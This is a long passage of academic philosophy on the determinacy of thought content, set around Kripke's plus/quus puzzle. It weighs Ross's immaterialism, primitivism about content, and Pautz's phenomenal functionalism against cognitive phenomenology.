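Ross defends the first premise by appeal to what validity requires. Suppose Ann reasons that if it's raining the match is off, that it's raining, and so that the match is off. Her reasoning is valid because no inference of this form can lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever the sentences are about. If her reasoning were equally an instance of another form that sometimes leads from truths to a falsehood, it would not be valid. So the form has to be completely present in a single inference, even though she will never make most of the other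 inferences of that form. Similarly, if Ann really squares four, she is doing something that would work for any number, including those too long for her to write down.

For the second premise Ross uses Kripke's quus and similar functions. One of these matches ordinary sums for 10<sup>40</sup> years and gives answers that are too big by one after that. If the universe ends sooner, nothing a calculator ever prints will show that it wasn't computing this function. He adds that infinitely many answers wouldn't help, because a machine that had correctly added every pair of even numbers might still have gone wrong with odd ones. In his view a calculator "adds the way puppets walk", and only simulates addition.

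Kripke's sceptic concludes from such cases that there is no fact about which function someone means. Ross thinks this is the wrong conclusion to draw about machines. He argues that if nothing makes it the case that a machine is adding rather than quadding, it isn't adding. But we do add, so he concludes that we are not just physical objects.

The first premise is a version of Determinacy and the second is at least as strong as Openness. Ross doesn't need Phenomenal fixing. If Ann is determinately thinking of plus, and the physical facts don't necessitate that she is, then some fact about her goes beyond the physical facts, whether or not she has any cognitive phenomenology. Horgan and Tienson cite his paper as congenial to theirs. But it also shows that Determinacy and Openness are enough to commit them to rejecting physicalism, without their appeal to what thinking is like. Goff's argument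 about Mary is different, because it starts from the experience of understanding "plus".

A physicalist will reject Ross's second premise for the same reasons she rejects Openness. The example of the 10<sup>40</sup> years doesn't give the premise much support. If a calculator contains no clock that could affect its sums, it isn't disposed to start adding one to its results at a certain date, and its dispositions are physical facts about it. Kripke's rivals to addition, which differ from it only for numbers too large for the machine to handle, are harder to exclude. Ross also grants that physical things can have definite structures, such as the ring in a benzene molecule. He says these are not pure functions, because a description of them has to mention what kind of matter they contain. But a neural identity theorist could say the same about Ann's thinking of plus, and ask why it couldn't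 be definite in the way a benzene ring is.

Others will reject the first premise and say that people, like calculators, only simulate addition. Ross replies that this view defeats itself, because anyone who says that we never really add must have a determinate thought of what addition is. This doesn't seem decisive to me. Someone can use vague words to say that all words are vague, and she can likewise say that no thought picks out exactly one function, without exempting that thought. She would have to give up the claim that there is one particular function, addition, that we fail to perform, but she doesn't need that claim.

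Dillard's *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) raises two objections to Ross and concludes that he hasn't shown that thinking is immaterial. Feser's *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013) defends Ross but agrees with Dillard that a good deal depends on how Ross uses Kripke. Ross needs the mind to be determinate where physical processes aren't, but Kripke's sceptic thinks that looking into your own mind can't settle what you mean either. If the words "I mean plus by 'plus', and not quus!" run through your head, he can ask what you meant by those words.

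Feser answers that Kripke's point applies to sensations, mental images and inner speech, and that Ross never thought any of these could fix what a thought is about. Ross belongs to the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, which treats sensations and images as bodily and only the grasp of concepts as immaterial. A mental image of a thousand-sided figure looks no different from an image of a ten-thousand-sided figure or a circle. But you can think about the first figure without confusing it with the others, so the image can't determine which figure you are thinking about.

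If Feser is right, Ross can accept Kripke's objection to raw feels and use it against other dualists. A phenomenal intentionalist would say that there is also something it is like to grasp a concept, and that this differs from what it is like to have an image. Feser does not argue that there is nothing it is like to grasp a concept, but on his account the determinacy comes from the grasping, and he doesn't need to mention what the grasping is like.

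But Ross explains no better than the dualist does why a brain in state M should belong to someone who is adding and not quadding. Ann's brain clearly has something to do with her adding, since a blow to the head can stop her, yet Ross thinks that no known science could explain how we get from material things to the abstract understanding of them.

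## Whether primitive content does the work instead of consciousness

Ross could argue that Ann is determinately adding without saying anything about what adding is like for her. Primitivists about content can do the same with a shorter argument. They hold that what it is for Ann to be thinking of plus can't be explained in other terms. Her dispositions, neurons and experience may all have something to do with it, but thinking of plus doesn't consist in any of them. Physicists treat electric charge similarly. They can say what an electron's charge does, but they don't explain the charge as being something else.

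Brentano's thesis is the claim that aboutness is irreducible. Quine accepted it and took it as a reason to keep talk of meaning out of science, whereas primitivists take it as a reason to count meaning among the basic features of the world.

### An answer to Kripke that leaves out experience

Kripke's sceptic argues by elimination. He finds that each fact he considers about Ann fits quus as well as plus. Paul Boghossian pointed out in 1989, as Pautz notes, that Brentano's thesis answers this argument. The sceptic looks only at facts we can state without the word "means". The primitivist says this leaves out the fact that Ann means plus. The sceptic can't object that this fact fits quus too, because someone who determinately means plus doesn't mean quus.

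Kripke thought this answer was desperate, because it leaves the state of meaning plus mysterious and doesn't explain how a state of a finite mind could settle the right answers to infinitely many sums. But phenomenal intentionalists aren't well placed to make this objection. An experience with plus built into it is also a state of a finite mind, and Strawson says only that it can settle all those answers, without explaining how.

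So the determinacy of thought alone gives us no reason to appeal to experience. Pautz objects that Graham, Horgan and Tienson overlook Brentano's thesis when they argue that only cognitive phenomenology could fix what the physical facts don't. They can't dismiss the thesis either, since their own remarks suggest they are primitivists too.

### The same facts as dualism

Primitivists hold that thinking of plus isn't really something else, which leaves open whether someone could be physically just like Ann without thinking of plus. A primitivist who says that only laws of nature connect Ann's brain with her thought is a dualist about content and can keep Openness. Another primitivist may instead say that the physical facts necessitate the thought, although nothing explains why. In *A Simple View of Consciousness*, Pautz calls a view of this second kind primitivist physicalism. His subject there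 is sensory consciousness, which he takes to be a primitive relation between people and properties such as roundness. He extends the label to thought in his paper on cognitive phenomenology.

He compares the view to Moore's view of goodness. Moore denied that goodness is pleasantness or any other natural property, but thought that two things alike in all natural respects must be equally good. A primitivist physicalist likewise denies that thinking of plus is any neural, functional or tracking property, but holds that anyone physically just like Ann must be thinking of plus.

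| | Reductive physicalism | Primitivist physicalism | Dualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Ann's thinking of plus something extra, beyond the ordinary physical and functional facts? | no | yes | yes |
| Could a physical duplicate of Ann be thinking of quus? | no | no | yes |
| What connects her brain with her thought? | an identity | a brute necessity | a basic law of nature |

Primitivist physicalism therefore agrees with dualism about which facts there are, and disagrees only about what is possible. Suppose God has just put all the particles in place. A reductive physicalist thinks he has already made Ann's thought, just as someone who has placed all the dots in a symmetrical picture has already made it symmetrical. A dualist thinks God still has to choose the laws that connect brains with thoughts. A primitivist physicalist thinks God has nothing left to choose, but that something new still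 appears, as if a coat of varnish had to form whenever the dots made a certain pattern.

On this view, facts about content are additional to the ordinary physical facts but are fixed by them. If Ann's experience of thinking is one of these additional facts, it can make her thought determinate in a way that no neural or functional fact does, but it can't settle anything that the physical facts leave open.

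### Whether it is still physicalism

Primitivist physicalism counts as physicalism if physicalism only requires the physical facts to necessitate all the others. Pautz calls it physicalist in this broad sense, but stresses that the primitive relation is an extra element of the world. The comparison with Moore suggests that the broad sense is too broad. Moore is the standard example of a non-naturalist about goodness, although he thought that natural properties necessitate it.

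Whatever we call the view, it loses the main advantage that physicalists claim over dualists, which is avoiding danglers. According to the Blog of the APA's *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018), brute necessary connections between mental and physical properties count against a theory for the same reason that brute laws count against dualism. It quotes Jaegwon Kim, who in 1989 was sceptical of any claim of mental supervenience that we would have to "accept on faith" as an unexplainable fact.

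The article recommends grounding physicalism instead, on which Ann thinks of plus in virtue of her physical state. Her physical state then necessitates the thought, but creatures with different brains can still have the same thought, because grounding runs only one way. This improves on bare necessitation if we can say why Ann's physical state grounds thinking of plus and not thinking of quus. If we can't, we have only replaced an unexplained necessity for each thought with an unexplained grounding claim. Pautz's *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream* has an epigraph that lets readers call grounding physicalism "dualism" or "emergentism" if they like.

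Chalmers thinks that brute necessities of this kind don't exist. We can conceive of a liquid that looks and behaves like water but isn't H2O, and there could be such a liquid, though it would be wrong to call it water. But when we conceive of a physical duplicate of Ann who thinks of quus, a primitivist physicalist has to say that what we conceive is impossible, not just misdescribed. In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers says that there are no independently plausible examples of such necessities and no good explanation of why they would exist. He also argues that what is possible is too closely tied to what we can coherently conceive for there to be any. Levine, one of his critics, argues that such necessities need not be brute.

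Pautz's own objection is that a primitivist has no reason to believe that the physical facts necessitate consciousness. We can't conceive of a world that matches ours atom for atom but has no mountains, so we would be justified in thinking that the physical facts necessitate mountains even if we couldn't reduce being a mountain to anything else. Consciousness is different, because many people can conceive of zombies. Physicalists usually answer that simplicity, or the need to explain how the mind affects the body, outweighs this intuition. But Pautz points out that these are reasons to *reduce* consciousness, which a primitivist has given up on doing. He therefore thinks primitivists should prefer dualism, though he doesn't find the choice between the two views very interesting, because they are equally complicated.

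A primitivist about content but not experience could resist Pautz here. A person with exactly Ann's brain, history and experience who means something else by "plus" is much harder to imagine than a zombie. Yet Kripke's sceptic can at least describe such a person without contradiction, which he can't do for a world physically identical to ours but without mountains.

The two views also share a problem about causes. When Ann writes down "4", her neural activity seems to be enough to move her hand. If her thinking of plus is a further fact, it is either a second sufficient cause of the same movement or no cause at all. A physicalist who identifies the thought with the neural activity avoids this problem, because there is then only one cause. A primitivist physicalist still faces it, because she holds that the thought and the neural activity are distinct, as a dualist does, even though she adds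 that one necessitates the other.

### Building content out of patterns in experience

A phenomenal intentionalist may hope to avoid treating content as primitive by explaining how experience produces it. In *Phenomenal Intentionality: Reductionism vs. Primitivism*, Woodward (2018) complains that philosophers who think phenomenal properties necessitate content have mostly not explained why or how these properties do so. He makes an exception for Katalin Farkas and Farid Masrour, but rejects the reductive theories they offer.

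Farkas and Masrour think that experiences get their content from systematic relations, especially from how they change as we move. On their view, if a creature's whole mental life were one unchanging expanse of red, or a chaotic swarm of colours, its experiences would not be about anything, because nothing in them would distinguish a world outside the creature from the experiences themselves. When you look at a cup on a table, by contrast, the cup-shaped patch slides across your visual field as you turn your head and returns when you turn back, and when you reach out you feel an edge where you saw one. An afterimage follows your eyes wherever they go and doesn't seem to be on the table.

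White (2023), in *A Structuralist Theory of Phenomenal Intentionality*, develops this approach and defends it against Woodward. Woodward had asked why awareness of a pattern in experience should amount to being presented with something, instead of just being awareness of a pattern, and, if it does, why the pattern presents these objects and properties and not others.

White answers the first question by saying that an orderly experience seems to come from something stable that exists independently of it, and so seems to be an experience of that thing. This describes ordinary perception well. But an experience that seems to come from an independent thing arguably already represents that there is such a thing. If so, White has described what it is like to have an experience with content, but hasn't explained that content in terms of anything more basic.

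White answers the second question by appealing to evolution. Sharp changes in the light reaching the eye usually come from the edges of objects, and noticing edges was useful to our ancestors, so our visual systems group colours into outlines. This explains why we have experiences of edges and not of prices or weights. But White admits it doesn't explain why we have experiences of edges and not of undetached edge parts, which were in the same places and would have been just as useful to notice. He thinks only the character of the experience determines which of these the experience represents, and that it has one content and not the other by its nature. He adds that every phenomenal intentionalist has to stop explaining at a point like this, because if something other than phenomenal character explained why an experience has its content, that thing would determine the content.

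If White is right, reductive theories give phenomenal intentionalists the least help with determinacy, where they need it most. The patterns might explain why experience is about anything at all, but Quine's puzzle was about what settles whether we refer to rabbits or rabbit parts. Arithmetic, which White doesn't discuss, raises the same problem. Ann's experiences of counting and adding form a finite pattern, which fits plus and quus equally well.

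Woodward himself holds that only some experiences have content and that they have it as a brute fact. White complains that this avoids the question of why only some experiences have it. But Woodward says more about what is primitive in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, where he distinguishes two ways a quality can be present in consciousness. When you see a red apple, redness is really there in your experience, and you also attribute redness to the apple. If you kept the attribution without the redness that is really there, you would be imagining the apple, not seeing it. The attributed quality is a content, and it is "primitively given" to the mind.

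Woodward is therefore not a primitivist in quite the way that Boghossian's answer to Kripke requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think that phenomenal states ground content. On this reading, Ann's thought has its content because of her experience, but nothing explains why an experience of that kind comes with that content.

### Whether the feel contributes anything

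If content is primitive, phenomenal intentionalists have to say what consciousness does that primitive content doesn't. Pautz thinks a phenomenal intentionalist who gives up on reduction just adopts the old primitivist answer to Quine and Kripke and adds that the primitive property has a non-sensory feel.

We can test whether primitive content or consciousness makes meaning determinate by removing each in turn. If Ann keeps the primitive property of thinking of plus but loses the feel, a primitivist of Boghossian's sort will say that she still determinately means plus. If she keeps the feel but loses the primitive content, she is left with something like Kripke's headache, which fits quus as well as plus. The primitive content alone seems to make her meaning determinate, and the feel merely accompanies it.

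Someone who agrees with Woodward won't accept the first half of this test, because Woodward thinks the content depends on the experience. The experience then contributes something, but in the way a password helps open an account. The account won't open without the right password, but nothing about that string of letters suits it to this account. Similarly, if it is a brute fact that a certain phenomenal character brings plus with it, then nothing about the character, considered apart from its content, makes it suited to plus rather than quus.

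Perhaps the feel of a thought helps us know what we are thinking. Pitt argues that we can know this in a special, direct way only if each thought has its own distinctive character. Pautz replies that Russell allowed direct acquaintance with things that aren't phenomenal, such as two and two's making four. He also imagines a man who lacks cognitive phenomenology. The man sees a tomato, the words "that's a round tomato" run through his inner speech, and he agrees, without any inference, that he believes there is a round tomato. It would be strange to deny that he knows what he believes. But even if Pitt is right, his argument is about how Ann knows that she is thinking of plus, and the feel could help her know this without making it true.

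### If character and content are one thing

These tests assume that the feel and the content are two things, which Mendelovici and Pitt deny. Mendelovici argues that when you look at a white page, you find only one whiteness in your experience. You can describe it as what the experience is like or as the colour the experience represents the page as having. If these were different, you would expect to find two whitenesses, or to have to choose arbitrarily which description was correct. On her view and Pitt's, it makes no sense to ask whether it is the phenomenal character of Ann's thought or its content that excludes quus.

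This is a good reply to the charge that consciousness merely accompanies content. But if the content of Ann's thought and its phenomenal character are the same thing, it is harder to say that her thought is about plus *because* of what it is like, since we could equally say that it has that character because it is about plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that an identity theory is reductive only if phenomenal descriptions are more basic than descriptions of content, as descriptions in terms of H2O are more basic than descriptions in terms of water. But nobody has described what it is like for Ann to think of plus, without mentioning plus, in a way that excludes quus. So the identity theorist seems to accept primitive content, as Boghossian's primitivist does, and to add that this content is an experience.

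The identity theorist is wrong if character and content can ever occur separately, since a thing can't be present without itself. White thinks that two experiences with different characters might share a content, just as a different lump of clay could have made up the same statue. He also says that contents can be accurate or inaccurate, whereas characters can't. The second point isn't very strong, because a description can sound odd and still be true. It sounds odd to call what an experience is like "accurate", but it once sounded odd to call lightning an electrical discharge.

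Moods might have character without content. Mendelovici says that moods represent emotional qualities that nothing has. Woodward finds it hard to believe that the feeling of grief is just a misrepresentation. But even if he is right about grief, Ann's thought might still be identical to its character, since an identity theory of thoughts needn't extend to moods.

Unconscious states with determinate content would be a more serious problem. Woodward describes experiments in which people heard a sentence with one sound missing. When the sentence was "It was found that the *eel was on the axle", they reported hearing "wheel", and when it ended in "orange" they reported "peel". They seem to have inferred the word from what they know about axles and oranges without being aware of it, and Woodward thinks that these states have the same sorts of content as conscious beliefs. He is a phenomenal intentionalist,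 so he suggests that they somehow get their content from consciousness. Mendelovici thinks that most such states represent only in the thinner sense of tracking things and having functional roles, and that others may have a phenomenal character that we are unaware of.

The experiment doesn't decide between them. To hear "wheel" and not "peel", a brain needs to distinguish wheels from fruit peel, but not wheels from undetached wheel parts. A theory of tracking or functional role might explain how it does the former. To refute the identity theory, we would need an unconscious state that is as determinate as Ann's conscious thought of plus and doesn't get its content from consciousness. It is hard to see how an experiment could reveal one, since an unconscious process that computed quus would give the same results as one that computed plus on every sum we could test.

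The identity theory would be just as hard to confirm. It predicts that every difference in what people think goes with a difference in what their thinking is like, but so does the view that content and character are distinct and always occur together. The identity theory has the advantage of simplicity, because it needs only one unexplained connection, from Ann's brain to her conscious thought. Someone who separates character from content needs two, one from her brain to her experience and another from her experience to plus. But unless the identity theorist also identifies the thought with something neural or functional, the remaining connection is as much a dangler as the dualist's laws.

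## Whether sensory experience and interpretation leave anything for the phenomenology of thought to fix

If the phenomenology of thought fixes content, an identity, a law of nature or a brute necessity has to connect Ann's brain with her thinking of plus. Pautz thinks we need no such connection for thought, because a thought can be about something definite without having a phenomenology of its own. On his alternative, phenomenal functionalism, sensory experience is about the world by its own nature, and your beliefs are whichever ones make the best sense of you, given what you experience, what you do and how you use words. Phenomenal intentionalists would still be right that all determinate content comes from consciousness, but it would come from seeing, hearing, feeling and picturing things.

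### Three shells

The idea about making sense of people comes from Lewis, who held that you believe something if the best interpretation of you includes that belief. Nobody has to carry out this interpretation. It is best because it satisfies certain general principles better than its rivals, whatever anyone thinks of it.

One principle is that people mostly act in ways that would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. This isn't enough by itself, because a man who reaches for a round thing may want something round and believe it is in front of him, or he may want a saucer of mud and believe that is in front of him. So Lewis adds that people tend to have beliefs that are reasonable given their evidence, and desires that aren't crazy. The man sees something round, which gives him a reason to believe that something round is there and no reason to believe that mud is.

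Pautz objects that Lewis never properly explains what makes it the case that the man sees something round. If experiences have contents, the problem of content arises for them too, but Lewis's two principles apply only to beliefs and desires. Pautz therefore treats the content of sensory experience as basic and uses Lewis's principles for everything else.

In 2021 Pautz developed this into a theory with four stages. He follows a man called Karl (not the Karl born on Middle Earth) who starts out with no language and lives through all of human history. Suppose Karl comes to believe that there are three shells on the ground.

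At the first stage Karl only has an experience. It presents him with certain colours and shapes in a certain arrangement, and it would do so even if he were hallucinating. Pautz thinks the contents of experience are quite thin, so Karl's experience doesn't present the things as edible, for instance. But it gives him a reason to believe that three things that look a certain way are there.

At the second stage Karl has a belief. He keeps laying out three shells and stringing them into a necklace. The best interpretation is that he believes there are three shells and wants necklaces of three. The interpretation that he believes there are four and wants necklaces of four also fits his movements, but it is worse because it implies that he ignores his own experience for no reason.

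The third stage explains how words get their meanings. Karl's community already has beliefs about groups of three things, so a word can come to mean three because people conventionally use it to express those beliefs. At the fourth stage Karl can believe that there are three shells in a new way, by understanding and accepting a sentence that means this. His two ways of believing usually agree, but if he hallucinates a face, he may act afraid while sincerely accepting the sentence "There is no face there". Pautz says that Karl then believes in one way that there is a face and in the other way that there isn't.

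Language matters more with larger numbers. Suppose that some unconscious mechanism makes Karl wave his arms whenever he is in front of exactly 167 shells. We might say that he believes there are 167 and wants to wave at 167, or that he wrongly believes there are 168 and wants to wave at 168. His experience doesn't decide between these, because nobody can just see that there are 167 shells and not 168. So neither interpretation is best, and Karl has no belief about the exact number. Pautz takes this to explain why people without language can't have such beliefs. (Some people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do mathematics, but he points out that they still understand and accept mathematical sentences.)

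A theory on which thoughts are special experiences has more trouble explaining this limit. Experience in general doesn't require language, so it is unclear why a neuroscientist couldn't give Karl the experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 equals 125 before he had learnt any words.

### Plus without a feeling of plus

Karl's community reaches arithmetic gradually. Its members have words for the first few numbers, and they intend each further counting word to stand for the next number. With these words for somewhat larger numbers, they set up a system of numerals and then introduce the sign "+". They can use it for only finitely many sums and sometimes make mistakes, but Pautz thinks one simple rule fits their use best: accept "x + y = z" if and only if z stands for the number that equals x plus y. A rule for quus would need an extra clause about very large numbers. Ann thinks that two plus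 two equals four when she understands and accepts a sentence whose plus sign follows the simple rule.

Pautz argues that Karl can learn the word "plus" without acquiring a feeling of plus. Karl first handles three shells. He then learns to show numbers by pointing to parts of his body. For example, he points to his big toe to say that a pile contains 29 shells. Later he learns numerals and the word "plus". At each step he experiences new symbols and gets better at using them, and it seems strange to insist that one of these steps must also have given him a completely new kind of experience.

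But nothing in Karl's sensory experience excludes quus either. He has only seen small collections, which fit both plus and quus. The sceptic can also question the intention about counting words, since "the next number" might mean something that differs from the next number only beyond some enormous limit. Pautz has to say each time that the ordinary interpretation is simpler or, in Lewis's term, more natural. So sensory experience gives Karl his first beliefs about numbers, and naturalness determines that his later ones are about plus rather than quus.

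Lewis gives a reason to think that naturalness matters to belief. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but it is more reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green than that they are all grue. So if the best interpretation gives people reasonable beliefs, it will tend to give them beliefs about natural properties. Pautz thinks this also favours plus over quus.

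Horgan and Graham object that if naturalness helps to fix what we mean, that is an extra brute fact. Pautz answers that everyone already agrees that plus is more natural than quus, and that Horgan and Graham themselves need an extra law connecting Ann's brain with a feeling of plus. If they ask why reference should depend on naturalness, he replies that reference just is a relation that involves naturalness, and that identities don't need explaining. A neural identity theorist can also say that her identity doesn't need explaining. Pautz has one advantage, because his identity covers every word at once, whereas she may need a separate one for each thought.

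A sceptic might try reinterpreting the word "natural" as well, so that quus counts as natural. Stalnaker (2004) reports in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis answered a similar problem from Hilary Putnam by saying that an interpretation has to *be* natural, whatever the speaker's own word "natural" stands for. Stalnaker finds this reply wholly persuasive. But he notes that Lewis worked out his account of naturalness for sentences, and doubts that Lewis can extend it to thoughts without assuming that thoughts are already like sentences. This worry affects Pautz less, because his account of arithmetical thought starts from spoken sentences, and his account of belief before language interprets the whole person rather than symbols in the head.

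### How much can stay indeterminate

Pautz allows that some thoughts are indeterminate. He thinks that Ann's thought about 68 and 57 is perfectly precise, at least if numbers are unique objects and not constructions out of sets. Karl's thought that democracy is in trouble, by contrast, is quite indeterminate, because many equally natural rules fit how people use "democracy". Before Karl had language, it may also have been indeterminate whether he wanted to drink the substance with water's hidden nature or just anything watery. Understanding also comes in degrees, so it is hard to say whether a six-year-old who says "Daddy is a physicist" really thinks that her father is one.

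Pautz can explain why "plus" is more determinate than "democracy", because our use of "plus" is much more constrained and one simple rule fits it. Goff suggested to him that some brain states might just produce experiences with determinate contents, while others produce experiences with indeterminate contents. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why arithmetic would fall in the first group and politics in the second.

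Someone who distrusts naturalness could accept much more indeterminacy than Pautz does, and say that Ann's word "plus" is indeterminate between addition and the various quus functions. This would hardly affect her sums, since every sum she can do has the same answer on all of these functions, but it would affect general claims. Adding one to a number always gives a larger number, but quadding one to a sufficiently large number gives 5, so Ann's belief in the general rule would no longer be determinately true. If she also reinterpreted "number" to cover only numbers below the cut-off, the rule would still fail for the last of them. Indeterminacy about sums that nobody will ever do therefore spreads to simple laws that schoolchildren know, which is a good reason to look for a better account.

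### Charlie, the baby and Elmer

Even if Pautz's account works, Ann might also have a feeling of plus that fixes her content. Pautz argues against this with three cases that rely on the same idea. Defenders of cognitive phenomenology say it is distinct from every sensation and image. Distinct things can usually occur in any combination, as sights and sounds can, so any feeling of thinking should be able to occur with any pattern of sensation and behaviour.

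Charlie has the feeling that, according to Horgan and Tienson, makes someone think there is a picture on the wall behind them. But the words "there's a clock on the wall" run through his head, and he understands them as we do. If he imagines the wall, he imagines a clock. When someone asks him the time, he turns round to look. If that feeling fixes content, Charlie is thinking that there is a picture behind him, which Pautz finds impossible to believe.

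In a hypothetical case, a baby briefly has the feeling of thinking that two plus two equals four, perhaps because someone has altered a small part of its brain. It can't count and has no concept of plus, so Pautz thinks it isn't thinking about addition, whatever it feels.

Elmer sees a rabbit and says "There's a rabbit". Horgan and Tienson believe this thought feels different from a thought about undetached rabbit parts. Suppose the two feelings have always been swapped in Elmer, while all his sensations and dispositions are unchanged. He attends to the whole animal and insists he means the rabbit and not just a part of it. On Horgan and Tienson's view, he is still thinking about undetached rabbit parts.

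In one place, Horgan and Tienson require the thinker to have a sufficiently rich network of other experiences and thoughts. This requirement would exclude a mind with only one experience, but Charlie has an ordinary mental life, and Pautz says that even the baby has many experiences and thoughts.

A physicalist who identifies the feeling of thinking with a functional state will say that Charlie can't have the picture-feeling, since his state does everything a thought about a clock would do. The same answer works for the baby and Elmer. A neural identity theorist can't rely on it, because the swap in Elmer might be a swap of brain states that leaves everything he does unchanged. She has to accept that he means undetached rabbit parts, or else count more of his brain as part of the feeling.

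Some defenders of cognitive phenomenology accept that such cases are possible. In his later paper Pautz describes Karl, still without language, ducking because he sees a rock flying at his head. If feelings of thinking can occur in any combination, Karl could at that moment be judging, without noticing, that there is nothing in front of him but a stationary red cube. Goff thinks this is possible, though contrary to the laws of nature and hard to imagine. Kriegel agrees, but adds that in another sense Karl believes the obvious thing about the rock. This makes the case less shocking, but then the sense of "believes" that explains why Karl ducks doesn't involve cognitive phenomenology.

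Pautz replies to Goff that you can't conceive of such a switch happening in your own mind, and that if we allow things this hard to conceive, we might as well allow round squares. He also thinks that allowing the switch leads to an absurd scepticism, in which you may know that you are having *this* experience as you say "68 plus 57 equals 125" but can't be sure that it made you think of plus. A phenomenal intentionalist can answer that having the experience just is grasping its content, so there is nothing further to find out. That would protect Ann from mistakes about what she is thinking now, but it wouldn't help her tell whether she was thinking of the same function yesterday, since her words and working would be the same either way.

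### The holist reply

Charles Siewert denies that the baby case is possible. He is a holist about the feeling of thinking, meaning he thinks you can have such a feeling only as part of a suitable mental life. Michelle Montague, who also defends cognitive phenomenology, takes a similar view. On this view, thinking about addition requires an ability to count, but the feeling of thinking about addition still fixes the thought, because nobody can have the feeling without the ability.

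Pautz agrees that thought is holistic, but asks why the feeling should be holistic too. Identifying the feeling with a functional state would explain this, but most defenders of cognitive phenomenology reject functionalism. If the feeling is something distinct, Siewert has told us only that it can't occur without the ability, not why.

Pautz suggests a reply on the holist's behalf. On a view that Swoyer defended in 1982, a particle's mass is distinct from the dispositions that the laws of physics associate with it, but couldn't exist without them. The feeling of thinking about a picture might likewise be distinct from the disposition to imagine a picture, but impossible to have without it. Pautz objects that the holist would then need many brute necessary connections between feelings and abilities, in addition to those between brains and feelings. He also objects that the connections between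 feelings and abilities would be vague, because there is no exact list of the things you must be able to do to think about a picture, and it is odd for basic necessary truths to be vague.

There are more familiar examples of distinct features that can't occur apart. You can't hear a note that has a pitch but no loudness, for instance. So Pautz's assumption that distinct things can occur in any combination has exceptions. But any pitch can go with any loudness, so this example doesn't provide the more specific connection Siewert needs, on which the feeling of thinking about a picture goes with dispositions that concern pictures and not clocks.

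The holist could say that having the feeling consists in thinking a certain content, and that thinking this content requires certain abilities. That is a better explanation, but Pautz asks why thinking the content requires them. He can easily answer this on his own account, because what you believe depends on what best makes sense of your experience and behaviour, so someone whose experience and behaviour were all about clocks couldn't be thinking about a picture.

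A defender of cognitive phenomenology could instead say that Charlie, the baby and the rest of us share a content when we share the feeling, but not one we can express with ordinary words such as "picture" or "plus". Pautz replies that if nobody can give even a rough idea of what these contents are, we have no reason to believe in them. A physicalist has a further reason not to say this, because a content that doesn't involve plus can't settle whether Ann means plus or quus.

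### A duplicate who is sure that he means rabbit

To test whether determinate thought requires cognitive phenomenology, Pautz imagines a community of people who lack it but are like us in every physical and sensory respect. One of them, Elmer, is out hunting. He sees a rabbit, attends to the whole animal, says "Lo, a rabbit", feels hungry and pictures it as his dinner. If a philosopher tells him that he might mean undetached rabbit parts, he says that he obviously doesn't. Apart from the disputed phenomenology, all our evidence that the actual Elmer means rabbit also applies to this Elmer. Pautz concludes that these people's thoughts, including their arithmetical thoughts, are as determinate as ours.

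Horgan might answer that the feeling is the evidence that matters. According to Pautz, Horgan has said that such a duplicate could manipulate symbols perfectly without understanding any English. This is hard to believe when the duplicate is looking at three shells. He sees what we see and strings symbols together as we do, so he surely understands the thought that there are three shells there. Horgan's claim is easier to believe about a difficult sentence, but Pautz argues that seeing and using more symbols remains enough for understanding more all the way from the shells to such sentences.

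The duplicates would find it as obvious as Horgan and Graham do that their thoughts have determinate contents. Horgan and Graham have to count this as a mistake that comes only from fluent use of words and images. We are also fluent, so our conviction might have the same source, and a dualist can't use its strength to prove that we have the feeling.

Someone who doesn't believe in cognitive phenomenology can worry less about the duplicates, because she thinks we are the duplicates. She can also say that we are right to be sure we mean rabbit, and that our sensory experience and use of words make us right, rather than a feeling we find when we look inward.

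Pautz also asks you to imagine losing only the feeling of understanding. A friend says "Let's go to the bar later", you picture the local bar, and you ask what time. In the imagined case, every sound, image and emotion stays the same, along with everything you are disposed to do, but the feeling of understanding is gone. Pautz can't imagine this, although he can easily imagine life without hearing. Imagining someone who doesn't know English doesn't help, because the words would also sound different to them. Strawson suggested that without the feeling you would be very bored, but boredom is an emotion, and the emotions are supposed to stay the same. The test isn't conclusive, since Horgan uses similar cases to argue that cognitive phenomenology exists, and it is hard to know what to conclude when two careful people report different results.

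A better test uses arithmetical sentences of increasing difficulty, from "2 is greater than 1" to sentences about enormous numbers, imaginary numbers and complicated functions. Suppose you understand them all by ordinary standards, because you could explain each one with a little effort. Defenders of cognitive phenomenology think that you grasp the content of the early sentences in experience. By the end you surely don't, and reading the last sentence would have felt the same if it had meant something slightly different. Pautz points out that no place in the series stands out as the one where the grasping stops, although we might expect one to if introspection can tell us when we are grasping a content.

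The series causes more trouble for the arithmetical case than Pautz mentions. When Ann reads a sum too long to take in at once, she still means plus by the plus sign. If she has no experience of grasping this sum, something else makes her mean plus, and it could also make her mean plus when she reads that two plus two equals four.

Pautz offers an explanation of why the feeling seems to be there. Suppose you walk into a room and see a few old friends. Someone could have exactly your experience, including the sense of familiarity, without knowing who these people are. That seems impossible because you can recall what you know about your friends so easily that it seems to be part of what you see. Familiar words are similar. You could say at once what "democracy" means, so the meaning seems to be part of your experience of reading it.

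### Whether a physicalist can adopt the account

Physicalists can accept most of this. On Pautz's view, if you knew all of Ann's sensory experiences and all the functional facts about her, you could in principle work out a priori that she means plus. He would therefore deny that Saad's Mary has anything left to learn about Ann's thinking. On his view, thought would add no new gap to the one between brains and sensations.

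But Pautz isn't a reductive physicalist about sensations. He thinks an isolated brain could be conscious of roundness, so he denies that being conscious of roundness is a physical relation. He is neutral about whether brains give rise to this consciousness by contingent laws, as a dualist would say, or by metaphysically necessary ones. He hopes that a handful of principles will cover all the connections between brains and sensations.

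A reductive physicalist can keep Lewis's part of the theory and give it a physical basis, as Williams does in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). When Karl looks at a tomato, he is in a brain state whose biological function is to track round, red things. On Williams's view, being in that state is what it is for Karl's experience to represent something round and red. The experience gives him a reason to believe that such a thing is there, so the best interpretation attributes that belief to him.

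Pautz raises against Williams the same two objections he raises against other tracking theories. Williams has to deny that an isolated brain could share Karl's experiences, and he also faces the problem of Mary on black-and-white earth and Karl on Middle Earth. If it is indeterminate which colour someone is conscious of, it is indeterminate what reasons she has, and so what she believes.

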